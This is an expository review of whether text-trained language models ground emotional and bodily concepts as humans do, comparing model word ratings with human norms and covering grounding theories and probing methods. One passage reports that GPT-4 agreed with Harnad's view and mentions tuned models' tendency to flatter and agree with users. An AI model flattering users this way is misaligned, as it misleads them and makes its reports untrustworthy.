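# Do text-trained models represent emotional and bodily concepts the way humans do?

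## What it means for a text-trained model to represent a concept

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which learn from hundreds of billions of words or more. These models write fluently about hunger, toothache and grief, although they have no body and no family to lose. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how closely concepts learned from text resemble human ones. They disagree most about words whose meaning seems to come from sensation or feeling.

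Before learning the word "burn", a child has usually touched something hot, jerked away, felt the throbbing afterwards and seen a parent's alarm. The child then connects the word to that experience, and later uses (sunburn, burnt toast, burning with shame) build on it. A text-trained model has only the word and the words around it, which for "burn" include "stove", "blister" and "second-degree", but also "calories" and "bridges". The model converts each word, or piece of a word, into a vector (a long list of numbers) and uses the vectors in a passage to compute a probability for every possible next word. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next word more probable in that context. After enough training, words that appear in similar contexts have similar vectors.

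A text-trained model gets no sensory input from hot things. But people who had burnt their fingers wrote much of the text it learns from, and theories of meaning have opposite implications for how much of their experience that text preserves.

### Concepts from the senses

Grounding is a concept's link to perception, action or bodily feeling, beyond its links to other words. Theories of grounded cognition treat that link as central to what a concept is. *Perceptual symbol systems* (Barsalou, 1999) gave an influential account of how it might work. When someone touches a hot stove, for example, the sensory and motor areas of the brain enter a particular state. Attention selects a component of that state, such as the heat or the movement of pulling away, and association areas store a record of it. Later, when no stove is present, the association areas can partly reactivate the same sensory and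 motor areas. Records of the same component combine into what Barsalou called a simulator, which can produce endless variations on it. Simulators also form for inner states, and Barsalou's examples include "happy" and "hungry". On this theory, someone who reads that a cook burned her hand reproduces a little of the nervous system's activity during a real burn.

Barsalou noted that a digital computer converts its input into arbitrary codes. The string 1011, for example, might stand for a press of the period key without resembling it. He allowed that a machine could store and replay the states of its own input devices, but said its concepts would then be nonhuman. Because computers lack our senses and muscles, he wrote, they "should not be capable of implementing a human conceptual system".

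Part of Barsalou's evidence was that damage to the visual system disrupts people's grasp of categories they know mainly by sight, such as birds. Critics writing in the same journal issue were not persuaded that such links make up the concept. Thinking of a pencil may activate the brain's hand areas, but people who lose the use of their hands can learn to write with their feet, so the critics thought the hand movements looked more like an association than part of what "pencil" means. The philosopher Louis Charland complained that Barsalou had said almost nothing about emotion. The debate continues, and Trott, in *Language models and the ineffable*, sees good evidence that people simulate what they read, but much less clear evidence that they need to do so to understand it. This matters for language models because a system that lacks simulation may lose little if simulation merely accompanies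 understanding, but more text will not make up the difference if simulation is part of the concept.

In the other classic statement, *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked the reader to imagine learning Chinese from a Chinese/Chinese dictionary. This would be very hard for someone learning Chinese as a second language, though codebreakers manage something similar because they already have a first language and experience of the world. Harnad thought it would be impossible for someone learning a first language, because each unknown sign leads only to other unknown signs and the learner never finds out what any of them means. He proposed tying a set of elementary names directly to sensory input and building the rest of the vocabulary from them, through strings of the form "An X is a Y that is Z".

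Harnad aimed this argument at programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, not at neural networks, which he proposed as the part of the system that would learn to connect names with sensory input. A language model is a neural network that receives no sensory input. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that the same problem therefore arises for its vectors. Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, takes the same view of ChatGPT. He separates direct grounding, through the senses and action, from indirect grounding, through verbal description, and argues that indirect grounding depends on direct grounding. A reader who has never seen a volcano can learn about lava from a book because she has felt heat, but ChatGPT, on his view, has only verbal descriptions to learn from.

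### Concepts from the company of words

The opposing view starts from an idea from 1950s structural linguistics, that the contexts in which a word appears reveal much of its meaning. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, build on this idea to argue that a concept's meaning lies largely in its role, that is, in its relations to other concepts. People's concepts shape what they write, so text bears traces of those relations, much as the moon's path bears traces of gravity, and a learner can work backwards from the traces. Piantadosi and Hill also draw a comparison with mathematics, where one can sometimes reconstruct the shape of a many-dimensional system from a single measurement taken over time. They claim only that a learner might infer "some properties" of the real meaning from text, and they cite a finding that a model trained only on text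 recovered key features of the geometry of colour.

Pain vocabulary shows how this could work for "burn". Trott quotes the critic Elaine Scarry on a questionnaire that the psychologist Ronald Melzack helped to develop, in which patients choose words for their pain. "Throbbing" conveys little beyond distress by itself, but alongside "flickering", "quivering", "pulsing" and "beating" it describes a rhythm, which is one dimension of how pain varies. A program could learn that grouping from how people use the words, without ever having felt pain.

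Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), argue that such patterns do not amount to meaning. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents that speakers use them to convey, which concern things outside language. They imagine two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A brilliant octopus that knows no English taps the cable, learns to predict the replies, then cuts the cable and takes over one side of the conversation. It handles small talk well. When the remaining islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for comments, the octopus has no idea what "coconut" or "rope" refers to and falls back on "Cool idea, great job!" Then a bear attacks her, and she begs for a way to make a weapon out of sticks. Bender and Koller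 say the octopus must fail at this point. When they gave the same plea to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it replied with "You're not going to get away with this!" rather than a way to make a weapon.

The prediction in the story was that if a system had only form to learn from, its conversation would reveal this limitation. But Coelho Mollo and Millière observed in 2023 that models often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult, and a current chatbot also handles the bear example. This doesn't affect the story's definition, because the octopus still could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects, however well it talked.

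Piantadosi and Hill reply that Bender and Koller assume, without showing, that reference is the key to meaning. People can reason about "justice", which has no object to point at, and about an aphid-sized accordion, which does not exist. The concept of a "postage stamp" depends little on how stamps look, since one can imagine stamps made of glass or larger than a house. Their relation to payment, letters and delivery would stay the same. Bender and Koller's octopus lacks some parts of the concept of a coconut, such as its physical appearance, but has others.

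This reply helps more with some senses of "burn" than with others. A surgeon will call an injury a burn even when the heat has destroyed the nerves and the patient feels nothing there, so the medical term is rather like "postage stamp". But "a burning sensation" refers to the feeling itself, and relations to other words can at most locate that feeling among others.

Other replies argue that a model's words can still refer to things in the world. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports Mandelkern and Linzen's suggestion that a model inherits reference from the community whose texts it learned from, just as we can talk about the mathematician Peano without having met him. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) grants that the text already has meaning but attributes that meaning entirely to the people who wrote it, so that models avoid the grounding problem rather than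 solve it. Coelho Mollo and Millière make the dispute more tractable by distinguishing referential grounding, which connects a representation to a thing in the world, from sensorimotor grounding, which connects it to sensory and motor representations inside the same system. A model could have states that refer to burns without having anything that resembles heat on skin. In a 2022 survey of language technology researchers, roughly half said that text alone could give a model some non-trivial understanding of language, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*. The computer scientist Ellie Pavlick would rather examine models' representations than continue to argue through thought experiments.

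### Four questions about one concept

Looking at the representations requires a more exact question than whether a model "has" the concept. Four questions are worth keeping apart, because a model can do well on one and badly on another:

1. Can the model report the human judgement when asked for it?
2. Does it bring up the same content unprompted?
3. Does it encode the concept internally?
4. Does that encoding guide what it does?

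To test a model's reports, a researcher might ask it to rate how strongly people experience "burn" through touch, then compare its rating with people's own. A close match shows that the information is available to the model, but not how the model arrived at its rating, since written descriptions of hot stoves could be enough. Trott argues more generally that if researchers can put a task into words, a model may find a way to solve it using words, and that way may differ from how people solve it.

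To test which features a model produces without being asked about them specifically, *The Grounding Gap* (2026) uses property generation, a method from cognitive science in which participants receive a concept and list whatever features, situations or associations come to mind. A model might rate "burn" correctly for touch and pain but list fire, injury and first aid instead when no features are specified.

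A model can encode a concept internally without mentioning it or acting on it. Its internal states might distinguish passages about burning pain from passages about burning calories, even when its answer doesn't mention pain. The encoding may also have no effect on what the model does. If a user asks for a recipe and adds that she has just scalded her wrist, the model may encode the scald internally but give the recipe without addressing the injury.

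None of the four settles whether a model feels anything, because all of them concern what a system can do or how it is organised. Harnad insists that a complete account of doing would still leave feeling unexplained, even for a robot with senses and limbs that was indistinguishable from a person. Coelho Mollo and Millière are far more hopeful about grounding, but they likewise write, in a 2026 post for the Brains Blog, that having internal states with content does not entail having a mind or being conscious.

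### Norms and the human ceiling

Comparing a model with people requires a record of what people say. Psychologists collect norms by asking many people to rate words on a fixed scale, for example from 0 ("not at all") to 5 ("greatly"), and publishing the average for each word. Some norms cover sensorimotor dimensions, which measure how much people experience a concept through each sense or through actions of the hand, mouth or leg. Some add interoception, the sensing of internal bodily states such as hunger, nausea and heartbeat. Others record valence, or how pleasant a word is, and arousal, or how activating it is. Norms give a word such as "burn" a set of numerical ratings, but these leave out some information. An average hides differences between people, such as a firefighter and someone who has never had worse than a sunburn. A rating of 4.5 for touch shows that touch is important to the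 concept but doesn't describe what the touch feels like.

People also disagree with each other, which limits how closely any model can match their ratings. Researchers usually estimate this limit, called the human ceiling, for example by splitting the raters into two groups, averaging each group's ratings, and correlating the two sets of averages. A model that correlates with people at 0.76 has little room to improve if the two groups correlate at 0.80, but it falls clearly short if they correlate at 0.95.

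Models can also be compared with human data other than ratings. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used judgements in which people saw pictures of three objects and chose the odd one out. The researchers gave the model LLaMA3-70B written descriptions, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and took the internal vector from which it would produce the matching word. For each trio, they treated the two objects with the most similar vectors as the pair and the third as the odd one out. The model's choice matched the human choice 52% of the time, compared with 43% for FastText, an older method that assigns each word a single fixed vector. Guessing would score 33%, and the highest achievable score is well below 100% because people often choose differently from one another.

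Xu and colleagues also used representational similarity analysis, which tests whether two systems place the same pairs of items near each other or far apart. The individual numbers in the two systems don't have to correspond, so the method can compare a model with another model or with a brain. Their results are good evidence that training only to predict text can produce a humanlike arrangement of object concepts. But most of those concepts are things one can photograph, so the results give little reason to expect the same for emotional concepts such as grief.

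### Looking inside a model

As a model reads a passage it computes layer upon layer of intermediate vectors, its activations. Write $h(x)$ for the activation at some chosen layer when the model reads text $x$. To find a concept direction for burning pain, a researcher collects a set $P$ of texts that involve it and a comparable set $N$ of texts that do not, and subtracts one average activation from the other:

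$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h(x)$$

A new text whose activation lies far along $v$ probably involves the concept. The choice of $N$ matters because, if the burn stories all take place in hospitals and the others do not, $v$ will be partly a direction for hospitals.

A linear probe serves a similar purpose but learns its direction by adjusting the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until $w \cdot h(x) + b$ separates labelled examples. If the probe also works on texts it was not trained on, the information is present in a form that is easy to read off, but the model may not use it.

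Steering tests whether the model uses a direction $v$. While the model runs, the researcher replaces $h(x)$ with $h(x) + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, and observes how the output changes. If adding the direction for burning pain makes the model recommend cold water and a doctor, the direction can affect behaviour. Subtracting it is often more informative, because that tests whether ordinary behaviour depends on it. A large $\alpha$ can ruin the output altogether, so careful researchers also test random directions of equal length for comparison.

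These methods look for a concept that the researcher already has in mind. A sparse autoencoder can turn up others. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of features,

$$h(x) \approx b + \sum_i a_i(x)\, d_i,$$

where each $d_i$ is a fixed direction and only a few of the strengths $a_i(x)$ differ from zero for any one text. Researchers read the passages that activate a feature most and give it a name. The name is a hypothesis. A feature with the label "burning pain" may turn out to respond to medical leaflets, and steering with the feature is one way to find out.

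### How text-trained is a current model?

Bender and Koller limited their argument to systems that learn only by predicting strings. They accepted that photographs, or records of whether a conversation succeeded, could supply some of what text lacks. Few of the chatbots people now use would fall under the argument in its strict form. Many also learn from images, so their training data may pair the word "burn" with pictures of blisters and flames, though not with the feeling of heat. Some models for robots learn from camera images, the robot's joint positions and the outcomes of its movements. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to Google's Gemini Robotics as a case where training ties internal states to successful action.

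Tuning on human feedback is a less obvious departure from pure text prediction. Once a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further towards answers that people judge helpful, harmless and accurate. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this strengthens the case that the model's internal states refer to things in the world, because training now preserves states that help the model get facts about the world right. They do not think that images or a body are necessary or sufficient for reference.

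The same tuning makes a model's statements about itself harder to interpret. Harnad wrote *Language Writ Large* as a dialogue with GPT-4 and began by stating his view that such systems do not understand. GPT-4 agreed and added that they cannot experience the world subjectively. Harnad then asked it to suppress its "overtrained tendency to flatter and agree with what the user says". Whether a model says it knows what a burn feels like or denies it, the statement is therefore poor evidence about its concept of burning.

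## Human and model ratings of words

Researchers can avoid relying on a model's statements about itself by asking it how people experience a word, then comparing its answer with human norms. The fullest such comparison is *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* by Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that studied odd-one-out judgements. It uses two sets of English norms, which cover very different aspects of a word.

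The Glasgow norms contain ratings of 5,553 words by 829 people from the University of Glasgow community, with about 33 raters per word. Three of the nine scales concern feeling: valence, arousal, and dominance (how much control a word makes someone feel). Four others measure the size of what the word refers to, how strongly people associate it with male or female behaviour, how concrete it is, and its imageability, or how easily people can imagine it. Xu and colleagues left out the last two scales, familiarity and the age at which people learn the word.

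The Lancaster norms rate how strongly words relate to the senses and to actions of the body. About 3,500 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, rated nearly 40,000 words from 0 to 5. Six scales cover sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and interoception (sensations inside the body). Five more cover actions of the foot or leg, the hand or arm, the mouth or throat, the torso, and the rest of the head. Each list of words began with five clear examples, such as "echo" and "hungry", to help raters get used to the scale.

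### Putting the same questions to chatbots

Xu and colleagues gave four models almost the same instructions that the human raters had received. GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini were also trained on images. The models rated all 5,553 words on the Glasgow scales and the 4,442 words that appear in both sets on the Lancaster scales. PaLM failed to return ratings for many of these words.

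The models initially responded to the Lancaster questions with statements that they had no biological body. The researchers therefore replaced "do you experience" with "do human beings experience", and changed the Glasgow questions in the same way. They also described the five body parts in words, in place of the picture shown to the human raters. Each model did the whole task four times at a temperature of zero, a setting that removes nearly all randomness from its answers. The four runs are therefore more like one rater repeating the task than four different people.

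The first analysis calculated the Spearman correlation between the words' average human ratings and their average ratings across each model's four runs. This correlation is 1 if both sets of ratings put the words in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. For valence, the correlation was 0.93 for GPT-4, 0.90 for GPT-3.5, 0.87 for Gemini and 0.78 for PaLM. For arousal, it was 0.64 for both GPT models and 0.66 for Gemini.

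The GPT models agreed with the Glasgow raters on arousal only moderately, but about as well as another large group of people did. That group had rated English words for valence, arousal and dominance in an older set of norms that Xu and colleagues also used. The older valence ratings correlate with the Glasgow ones at 0.93, but the arousal ratings correlate at only 0.62. The models' arousal ratings agreed less well with the older norms, at 0.47 for GPT-3.5 and 0.43 for GPT-4.

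Correlations were generally lower on the Lancaster scales than on the Glasgow scales. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports median correlations of 0.64 for GPT-3.5 and 0.77 for GPT-4 across the seven Glasgow scales. Across the eleven Lancaster scales, the medians were 0.35 for GPT-3.5 and 0.57 for GPT-4.

### One rater against another

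Averages from dozens of people are much steadier than any one person's ratings, so Xu and colleagues also compared individuals. For each scale, they correlated the ratings of many pairs of people. They then correlated single runs of a model with single people, and tested whether these model-human correlations were lower than the correlations between people. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no evidence that the model-human correlations were lower.

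| Model | Glasgow scales (7) | Senses (6) | Body parts (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All comparisons | 16 of 28 | 4 of 24 | 2 of 20 |

Only GPT-4 matched people on any sense or body part. It matched them on four senses (sight, touch, taste and interoception) and two body parts (the hand or arm and the head).

The results for interoception vary widely between models. Xu and colleagues measured each shortfall with Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. GPT-4's shortfall on interoception was tiny, at 0.11, while GPT-3.5's was 1.84, PaLM's 3.46 and Gemini's 4.06. Yet Gemini's valence ratings agreed with individual people's ratings better than those people's ratings agreed with each other.

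It is easier to match people on this test than it sounds. Suppose each person's rating of a word is the population average plus a personal deviation, and that the deviations are unrelated to each other. If two people correlate at $r$, then one person correlates with the true average at $\sqrt{r}$. A model whose ratings correlate with that average at $c$ will correlate with a single person at about $c\sqrt{r}$. It matches human agreement when

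$$c\sqrt{r} \geq r, \quad \text{that is, when } c \geq \sqrt{r}.$$

If two people's ratings typically correlate at 0.36, a model's ratings need to correlate with the average at only 0.6 to agree with individuals equally well. A model can reach this threshold if its ratings have few idiosyncrasies. The low threshold explains how the GPT models could score just 0.64 on arousal and still agree with individuals better than individuals agreed with each other.

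Xu and colleagues also had more data for the Glasgow scales, with 22,730 pairs of people for each scale but only 105 for each sense and 196 for each body part, because few Lancaster raters had judged enough of the same words. With so many Glasgow pairs, even Gemini's shortfall of 0.08 on concreteness counted as a failure, while GPT-4's larger shortfall on interoception did not. GPT-4's result on interoception is therefore weak evidence that it equals a human rater. The models' many failures on the senses and body parts are more convincing, because the test was more lenient there.

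Every sensory and motor scale comes from Lancaster and every other scale comes from Glasgow, so some of the gap could come from differences between the two projects. The Glasgow raters were 22 years old on average and mostly women, whereas the Lancaster raters averaged 35 and were recruited online. Xu and colleagues tried to check this with other norms, and one result suggests that the wording of the question matters too. GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.66 on Lancaster's hand and arm scale, but at 0.88 on separate ratings of how people grasp objects. Those ratings cover only object words, so they may be easier to match.

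### Comparing the distances between words

A model could rank words fairly well on each scale and still get the relations between the words wrong. Xu and colleagues give the example of "pasta" and "roses", which might both score high for smell although pasta is much more similar to noodles than to roses. They used representational similarity analysis to test whether models captured these relations.

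The table uses invented ratings to show how the method works. Each word has scores for smell, taste and sight, in that order, from people and from two imaginary models. The lower rows give the distance between each pair of words.

| | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasta | 3, 5, 4 | 4, 4, 3 | 5, 3, 3 |
| Noodles | 2, 5, 4 | 3, 4, 3 | 2, 5, 3 |
| Roses | 5, 0, 5 | 5, 1, 4 | 5, 2, 4 |
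| Pasta to noodles | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| Pasta to roses | 5.5 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Noodles to roses | 5.9 | 3.7 | 4.4 |

The distances are ordinary straight-line distances. For people's ratings of pasta and roses, the calculation is

$$\sqrt{(3-5)^2 + (5-0)^2 + (4-5)^2} = \sqrt{30} \approx 5.5.$$

The next step is to correlate the model's three distances with the human ones. Model A gives different ratings from people but puts the distances in the same order, so its Spearman correlation is 1. Model B puts pasta closer to roses than to noodles, which swaps the ranks of two distances and gives a correlation of 0.5. Yet model B never reverses the human order of any two words on any individual scale. It only rates pasta a little too high for smell and too low for taste, and the two errors together bring pasta closer to roses than to noodles.

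With real data the procedure is the same, except that the researchers first make the scales comparable and then compare the distances among at least 50 words. Xu and colleagues did this separately for the Glasgow scales, the senses and the body parts. For the two GPT models together, the correlation with people was only about 0.02 lower for the senses than for the Glasgow scales, but about 0.21 lower for the body parts. For the two Google models, it was more than 0.2 lower for both the senses and the body parts. The decline was therefore uneven in both model families, although the paper's summary describes it as steady from non-sensorimotor to sensory to motor features. The GPT models were weakest on the relations between actions.

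### Did training on images make the difference?

GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on almost every scale, and Xu and colleagues suspected that GPT-4's training on images was a major reason. If so, the gains should be largest on scales related to vision. They measured how closely each scale relates to vision by its correlation with the sight scale in the human ratings, which was 0.69 for imageability, 0.62 for concreteness, and close to zero for taste and the torso. They then tested how well the strength of these correlations predicted GPT-4's gain on each scale.

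It accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5 ($R^2 = 0.70$) and 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM ($R^2 = 0.26$). In the earlier version of the study, the correlation for imageability rose from 0.26 with GPT-3.5 to 0.91 with GPT-4, and the correlation for sight rose from 0.27 to 0.76, but the correlation for the foot and leg rose only from 0.38 to 0.58. In that version, Xu and colleagues also repeated the analysis with other scales in place of sight, and the pattern weakened as the replacement became less visual.

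This is good evidence that the gains were largest on visual scales, but not that images caused them. GPT-4 was also a newer model than GPT-3.5, and the earlier paper acknowledges that little was publicly known about their other differences. Other results count against a large role for images. Gemini was trained on images, yet its agreement with individuals about sight fell further below the human level than that of text-only GPT-3.5. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o matched human ratings better than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini also handles images, so model size seems to matter as well.

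Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as GPT-4, which they cite to show that their main result holds for an openly available model. DeepSeek-V3 is also a text model, so if its overall performance extends to the visual scales, images were not necessary for GPT-4's scores. Training otherwise identical models with and without images would show the effect of images much more clearly than comparing commercial products.

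### Early-learned words

*Psycholinguistic Word Features* (Conde, González and colleagues, 2025) compared several other models with people, using other words, on seven Glasgow scales and the six Lancaster senses. Agreement was again generally better on the Glasgow scales. The study left out the body-part ratings because the instructions for human raters had included pictures.

In *How well do large language models mirror human cognition of word concepts?*, Hagihara and Miyazawa (2026) chose 695 English words that children learn early, reasoning that these words depend more on physical and social experience than on other words. They collected ratings on 21 scales from GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Llama 3.1, running each model ten times. The human ratings came from various earlier studies, so the results do not depend on one contrast between two sets of norms.

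All four models' ratings correlated with people's above 0.82 on concreteness, on imageability and on how easily a human body can interact with the thing a word names. The Llama 3.1 models learned from text, so a model can rate imageability well without having seen images. On arousal, all four correlations were below 0.45. Hagihara and Miyazawa used the same older arousal ratings as Xu and colleagues, who found a correlation of 0.43 for GPT-4, so the two studies agree closely. Newer models did little better on these ratings.

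They then grouped the 21 scales by how closely the models resembled people. The models were fairly humanlike on valence and touch. Interoception, arousal and dominance fell into the least humanlike group in at least two of the four models, along with the head, mouth, torso and leg scales. The division between bodily and non-bodily scales is less neat than the title of Xu and colleagues' paper suggests, since the models here did better on touch, a bodily sense, than on arousal, which was counted as non-sensorimotor.

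The arousal errors would mislead anyone who used the models' ratings in place of human ones. In the human data, a word's arousal is almost uncorrelated with the age at which children learn it (−0.03). The correlation was −0.25 with GPT-4o's ratings, which would suggest that children learn exciting words earlier, and 0.25 with GPT-4o-mini's, which would suggest that they learn them later.

The models also gave all small grammatical words low concreteness ratings, whereas people consider "in" and "more" more concrete than "of" and "because". Hagihara and Miyazawa suggest that this may be because the models lack a body. This explanation is plausible for "in", since people know about containers from handling them, but the study doesn't test it.

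All these comparisons used chatbots from 2023 and 2024, and current ones are far more capable. The scores are therefore better evidence of which scales are hard for models than of how well a model would do today.

### How much is in the text itself?

Commercial chatbots are a poor way to find out what text alone contains, because their training is secret and often includes images. Two studies from 2026 instead used word vectors, an older and simpler tool computed from large collections of text, and trained a small program to predict human ratings from them.

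Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, first collected new ratings from 378 Mandarin speakers on the same eleven dimensions as the Lancaster norms. They had vectors for 2,859 of the words. For each dimension they looked for weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that turn a word's vector $e_i$ into its human rating $r_i$, by minimising

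$$\sum_i (r_i - w \cdot e_i - b)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2.$$

The first part penalises wrong predictions. The second penalises large weights, which keeps the program from fitting chance patterns in the training words. Chen and colleagues trained it on nine-tenths of the words and tested it on the remaining tenth, then repeated this with a different tenth each time until they had a prediction for every word.

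The predictions correlated with the human ratings at 0.62 on average, from 0.39 for taste to 0.78 for sight. The distances between words in the predictions partly matched those in the human ratings, with a correlation of 0.54. For the word for "longing", the program predicted an interoception rating of 3.61, compared with a human average of 4.15, although it had been given no human rating of that word. For "breakfast", it predicted a taste rating of 3.04, and the human rating was 4.5.

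*Words that make SENSE* (Gupta, Mintz and Thomason, 2026) reports a similar test in English, using 34,110 words from the Lancaster norms and vectors from three text-only systems. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average squared error was 0.028 for a program that always guessed the average rating, and between 0.015 and 0.020 for programs that used the vectors. Their errors were smallest for taste and smell and largest for sight and hearing. The Chinese study seems to show the reverse, since its correlation was weakest for taste and strongest for sight.

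The two results are compatible because most words have nothing to do with taste. In the Chinese norms, more than 80% of words score below 1 for taste and for smell. A program that predicts nearly zero for all of them will make small errors, but a rank correlation also depends on whether it puts "longing", "traffic" and "committee" in the right order for taste, and that order is mostly noise. The correlation is probably low because text clearly separates foods from everything else and there is little else to predict. Chen and colleagues attribute it partly to a weak signal in the vectors, but their program explained a comparatively large share of the variance in taste ratings, which it could hardly have done with a weak signal.

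Gupta and colleagues also generated pronounceable nonsense words, used the vectors to predict which would suggest each sense or body part, and asked 281 students to choose. One question offered seven words and asked which three most related to hearing; "crilollering" was one of the intended answers. The students' choices correlated significantly with the predictions on six of the eleven dimensions. The correlation was strongest for interoception, at 0.73, and was not significant for smell, touch, the head, the mouth or the leg.

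Nonsense words have no history of use, so both the program and the students must have relied on their form. One of the words predicted to suggest inner sensation was "caeduseousness", and the letters "tion" made students more likely to choose a word for interoception. English uses "-ness" and "-tion" to form abstract nouns, including many names of feelings, such as "sadness" and "frustration". The result may therefore show that people and text models both recognise what words for feelings look like, which is much less than knowing about the feelings.

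Both studies concern what a model encodes, since each program needed thousands of human ratings to learn to read the vectors. They show that text carries a good deal of information about bodily experience, even where a chatbot's own ratings are poor. Fine-tuning a chatbot on human ratings might help it use that information, and *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026) examines this approach.

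### Could the models have memorised the answers?

The Glasgow and Lancaster norms are freely available online, so a chatbot's training data may include the human ratings it is tested against. This problem, called data contamination or leakage, occurs with other psychological material. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four widely used questionnaires and found that they could recall the questions, score them, and adjust their answers to reach a target score.

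Kello, Bruna and Thao (2025), in *Contextual assembly of lexical functions in large language models*, looked for signs that models recall published word ratings. They asked three GPT models and a Gemini model to rate 390 words on eleven scales, mostly from the Glasgow norms, and invited decimal answers. The published averages have several decimal places, but the models nearly always replied with whole or half numbers. Only the average over ten runs came close to the published figure. The models' ratings also matched human averages less closely on scales where people disagree more, such as arousal, dominance and humour. Recall would not obviously produce that pattern, since a published average is just as easy to copy when the people behind it disagreed.

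A further experiment used the Lancaster norms and changed only which words appeared together. The models saw either the original mixed lists or lists of words with similar human ratings for sight, plus ten extremely visual words as examples. The second format raised the average correlation for sight from 0.35 to 0.61, and the same approach raised the correlation for the mouth scale from 0.46 to 0.59. If the models were remembering the norms, the original lists should have helped at least as much. The gain is a little inflated, though, because the researchers sorted the lists by the human ratings, which gave the models a hint about the answer. Even so, some of the gap between models and people on the senses evidently comes from how researchers present the words.

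Kello and colleagues also asked the models to estimate how quickly people begin to read a word aloud. Psychologists have published these times for decades, so a model that recalled the published data should do well. The models' estimates explained only 10–15% of the variation between words, compared with 34% for a simple formula based on four properties, including a word's length and frequency.

Together these results make it unlikely that the models were just recalling the ratings from their training data. They don't rule out a subtler effect, in which training on text about norms teaches a model what sort of word gets a high score. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) recommends auditing the training data of fully open models, testing on ratings that are very unlikely to be in the training data, and using methods that detect whether a model was trained on a particular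 text. The word vectors in the Chinese study avoid most of the problem. Chen and colleagues chose them partly for this reason and tested them on words whose ratings they had held back.

Leakage would also mainly raise scores. It could inflate a model's 0.93 on valence, but it cannot easily explain why models with access to both sets of norms did so much worse on Lancaster's.

### Predicting the average person

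Xu and colleagues asked what "human beings" experience, which turned a question about the rater's own experience into one about other people's. A person might answer the original question by remembering the smell of a flower, but a model answering the revised one has to estimate what people generally say. Xu and colleagues reply that the model must still draw on its internal representations, which come from human writing. That is a fair point, but a model could estimate public opinion about smell well using representations very different from a person's.

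In *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?*, Trott (2024) found that GPT-4's ratings were at least as close to the group's average as a typical individual's in five of the six datasets with a human comparison. Trott also tested some words in context, since "market" suggests smell much more strongly in "fish market" than in "stock market". In context too, GPT-4's agreement with human ratings was weakest for interoception among the six senses, at 0.55, compared with 0.75 for touch.

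Models' ratings don't vary as people's do. Hagihara and Miyazawa found that each model's ten ratings of a word varied less than people's ratings. Kello and colleagues found that models tended to give more varied ratings to words on which people disagreed, but the correlation was weak, between about 0 and 0.5 on scales taken mostly from the Glasgow norms. A model may therefore match people's average arousal rating for "childbirth" but miss how differently a midwife, a new father and a teenager would rate it.

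### Where emotion belongs

The claim that models recover "non-sensorimotor" features depends on how Xu and colleagues sorted the scales. They counted a scale as sensorimotor only if its question named a sense or a body part. They therefore classed valence and arousal as non-sensorimotor, although they say that such scales may still involve the body and that emotion is closely related to interoception. For example, someone who rates "panic" as highly arousing may well be thinking of a pounding heart.

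The Chinese norms suggest how widespread this connection is. Interoception was the strongest of the eleven dimensions for 39% of the words, second only to sight, and many of these words were abstract. If emotional meaning depends on inner sensation, a high score on valence shows that a model can work out from text which words people find pleasant, not that it has recovered a part of meaning that is independent of the body. Pleasantness is unusually easy to work out from text because writers praise and complain all the time, but they seldom mention bodily changes such as a faster pulse.

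This would explain why the chatbots do so much better on valence than on arousal or interoception, but disagreement among human raters could also explain it. People agree less about arousal than about valence, and in the Chinese norms their interoception ratings were less consistent than their ratings for the other five senses. When people disagree, there is less of a consistent pattern for any model to match. Ratings also show only what a model can report once a researcher has named the dimension, so it is useful that *The Grounding Gap* combines a rating task with free listing.

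## What models leave out when they list associations freely

When people rate "nightmare" for emotion, the question itself brings emotion to mind. In property listing, people instead write down whatever a word makes them think of, and researchers sort the answers into kinds only afterwards. One person might answer "nightmare" with "fear", "sweating" and "waking up", and another with "sleep", "dream" and "horror film". Both would probably give the word a high rating for emotion, but only the first person's list mentions an emotion.

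Harpaintner, Trumpp and Kiefer (2018), in *The Semantic Content of Abstract Concepts*, collected such lists for 296 abstract German nouns from sixty people at Ulm University, with ten people for each noun. Two trained coders sorted the answers into categories. For "sympathy", they coded "hug" as sensorimotor, "friends" as social, and "joy" as an internal state or emotion. They coded "sun" and "karma" as verbal associations, a category that included both loosely related words and other abstract ideas.

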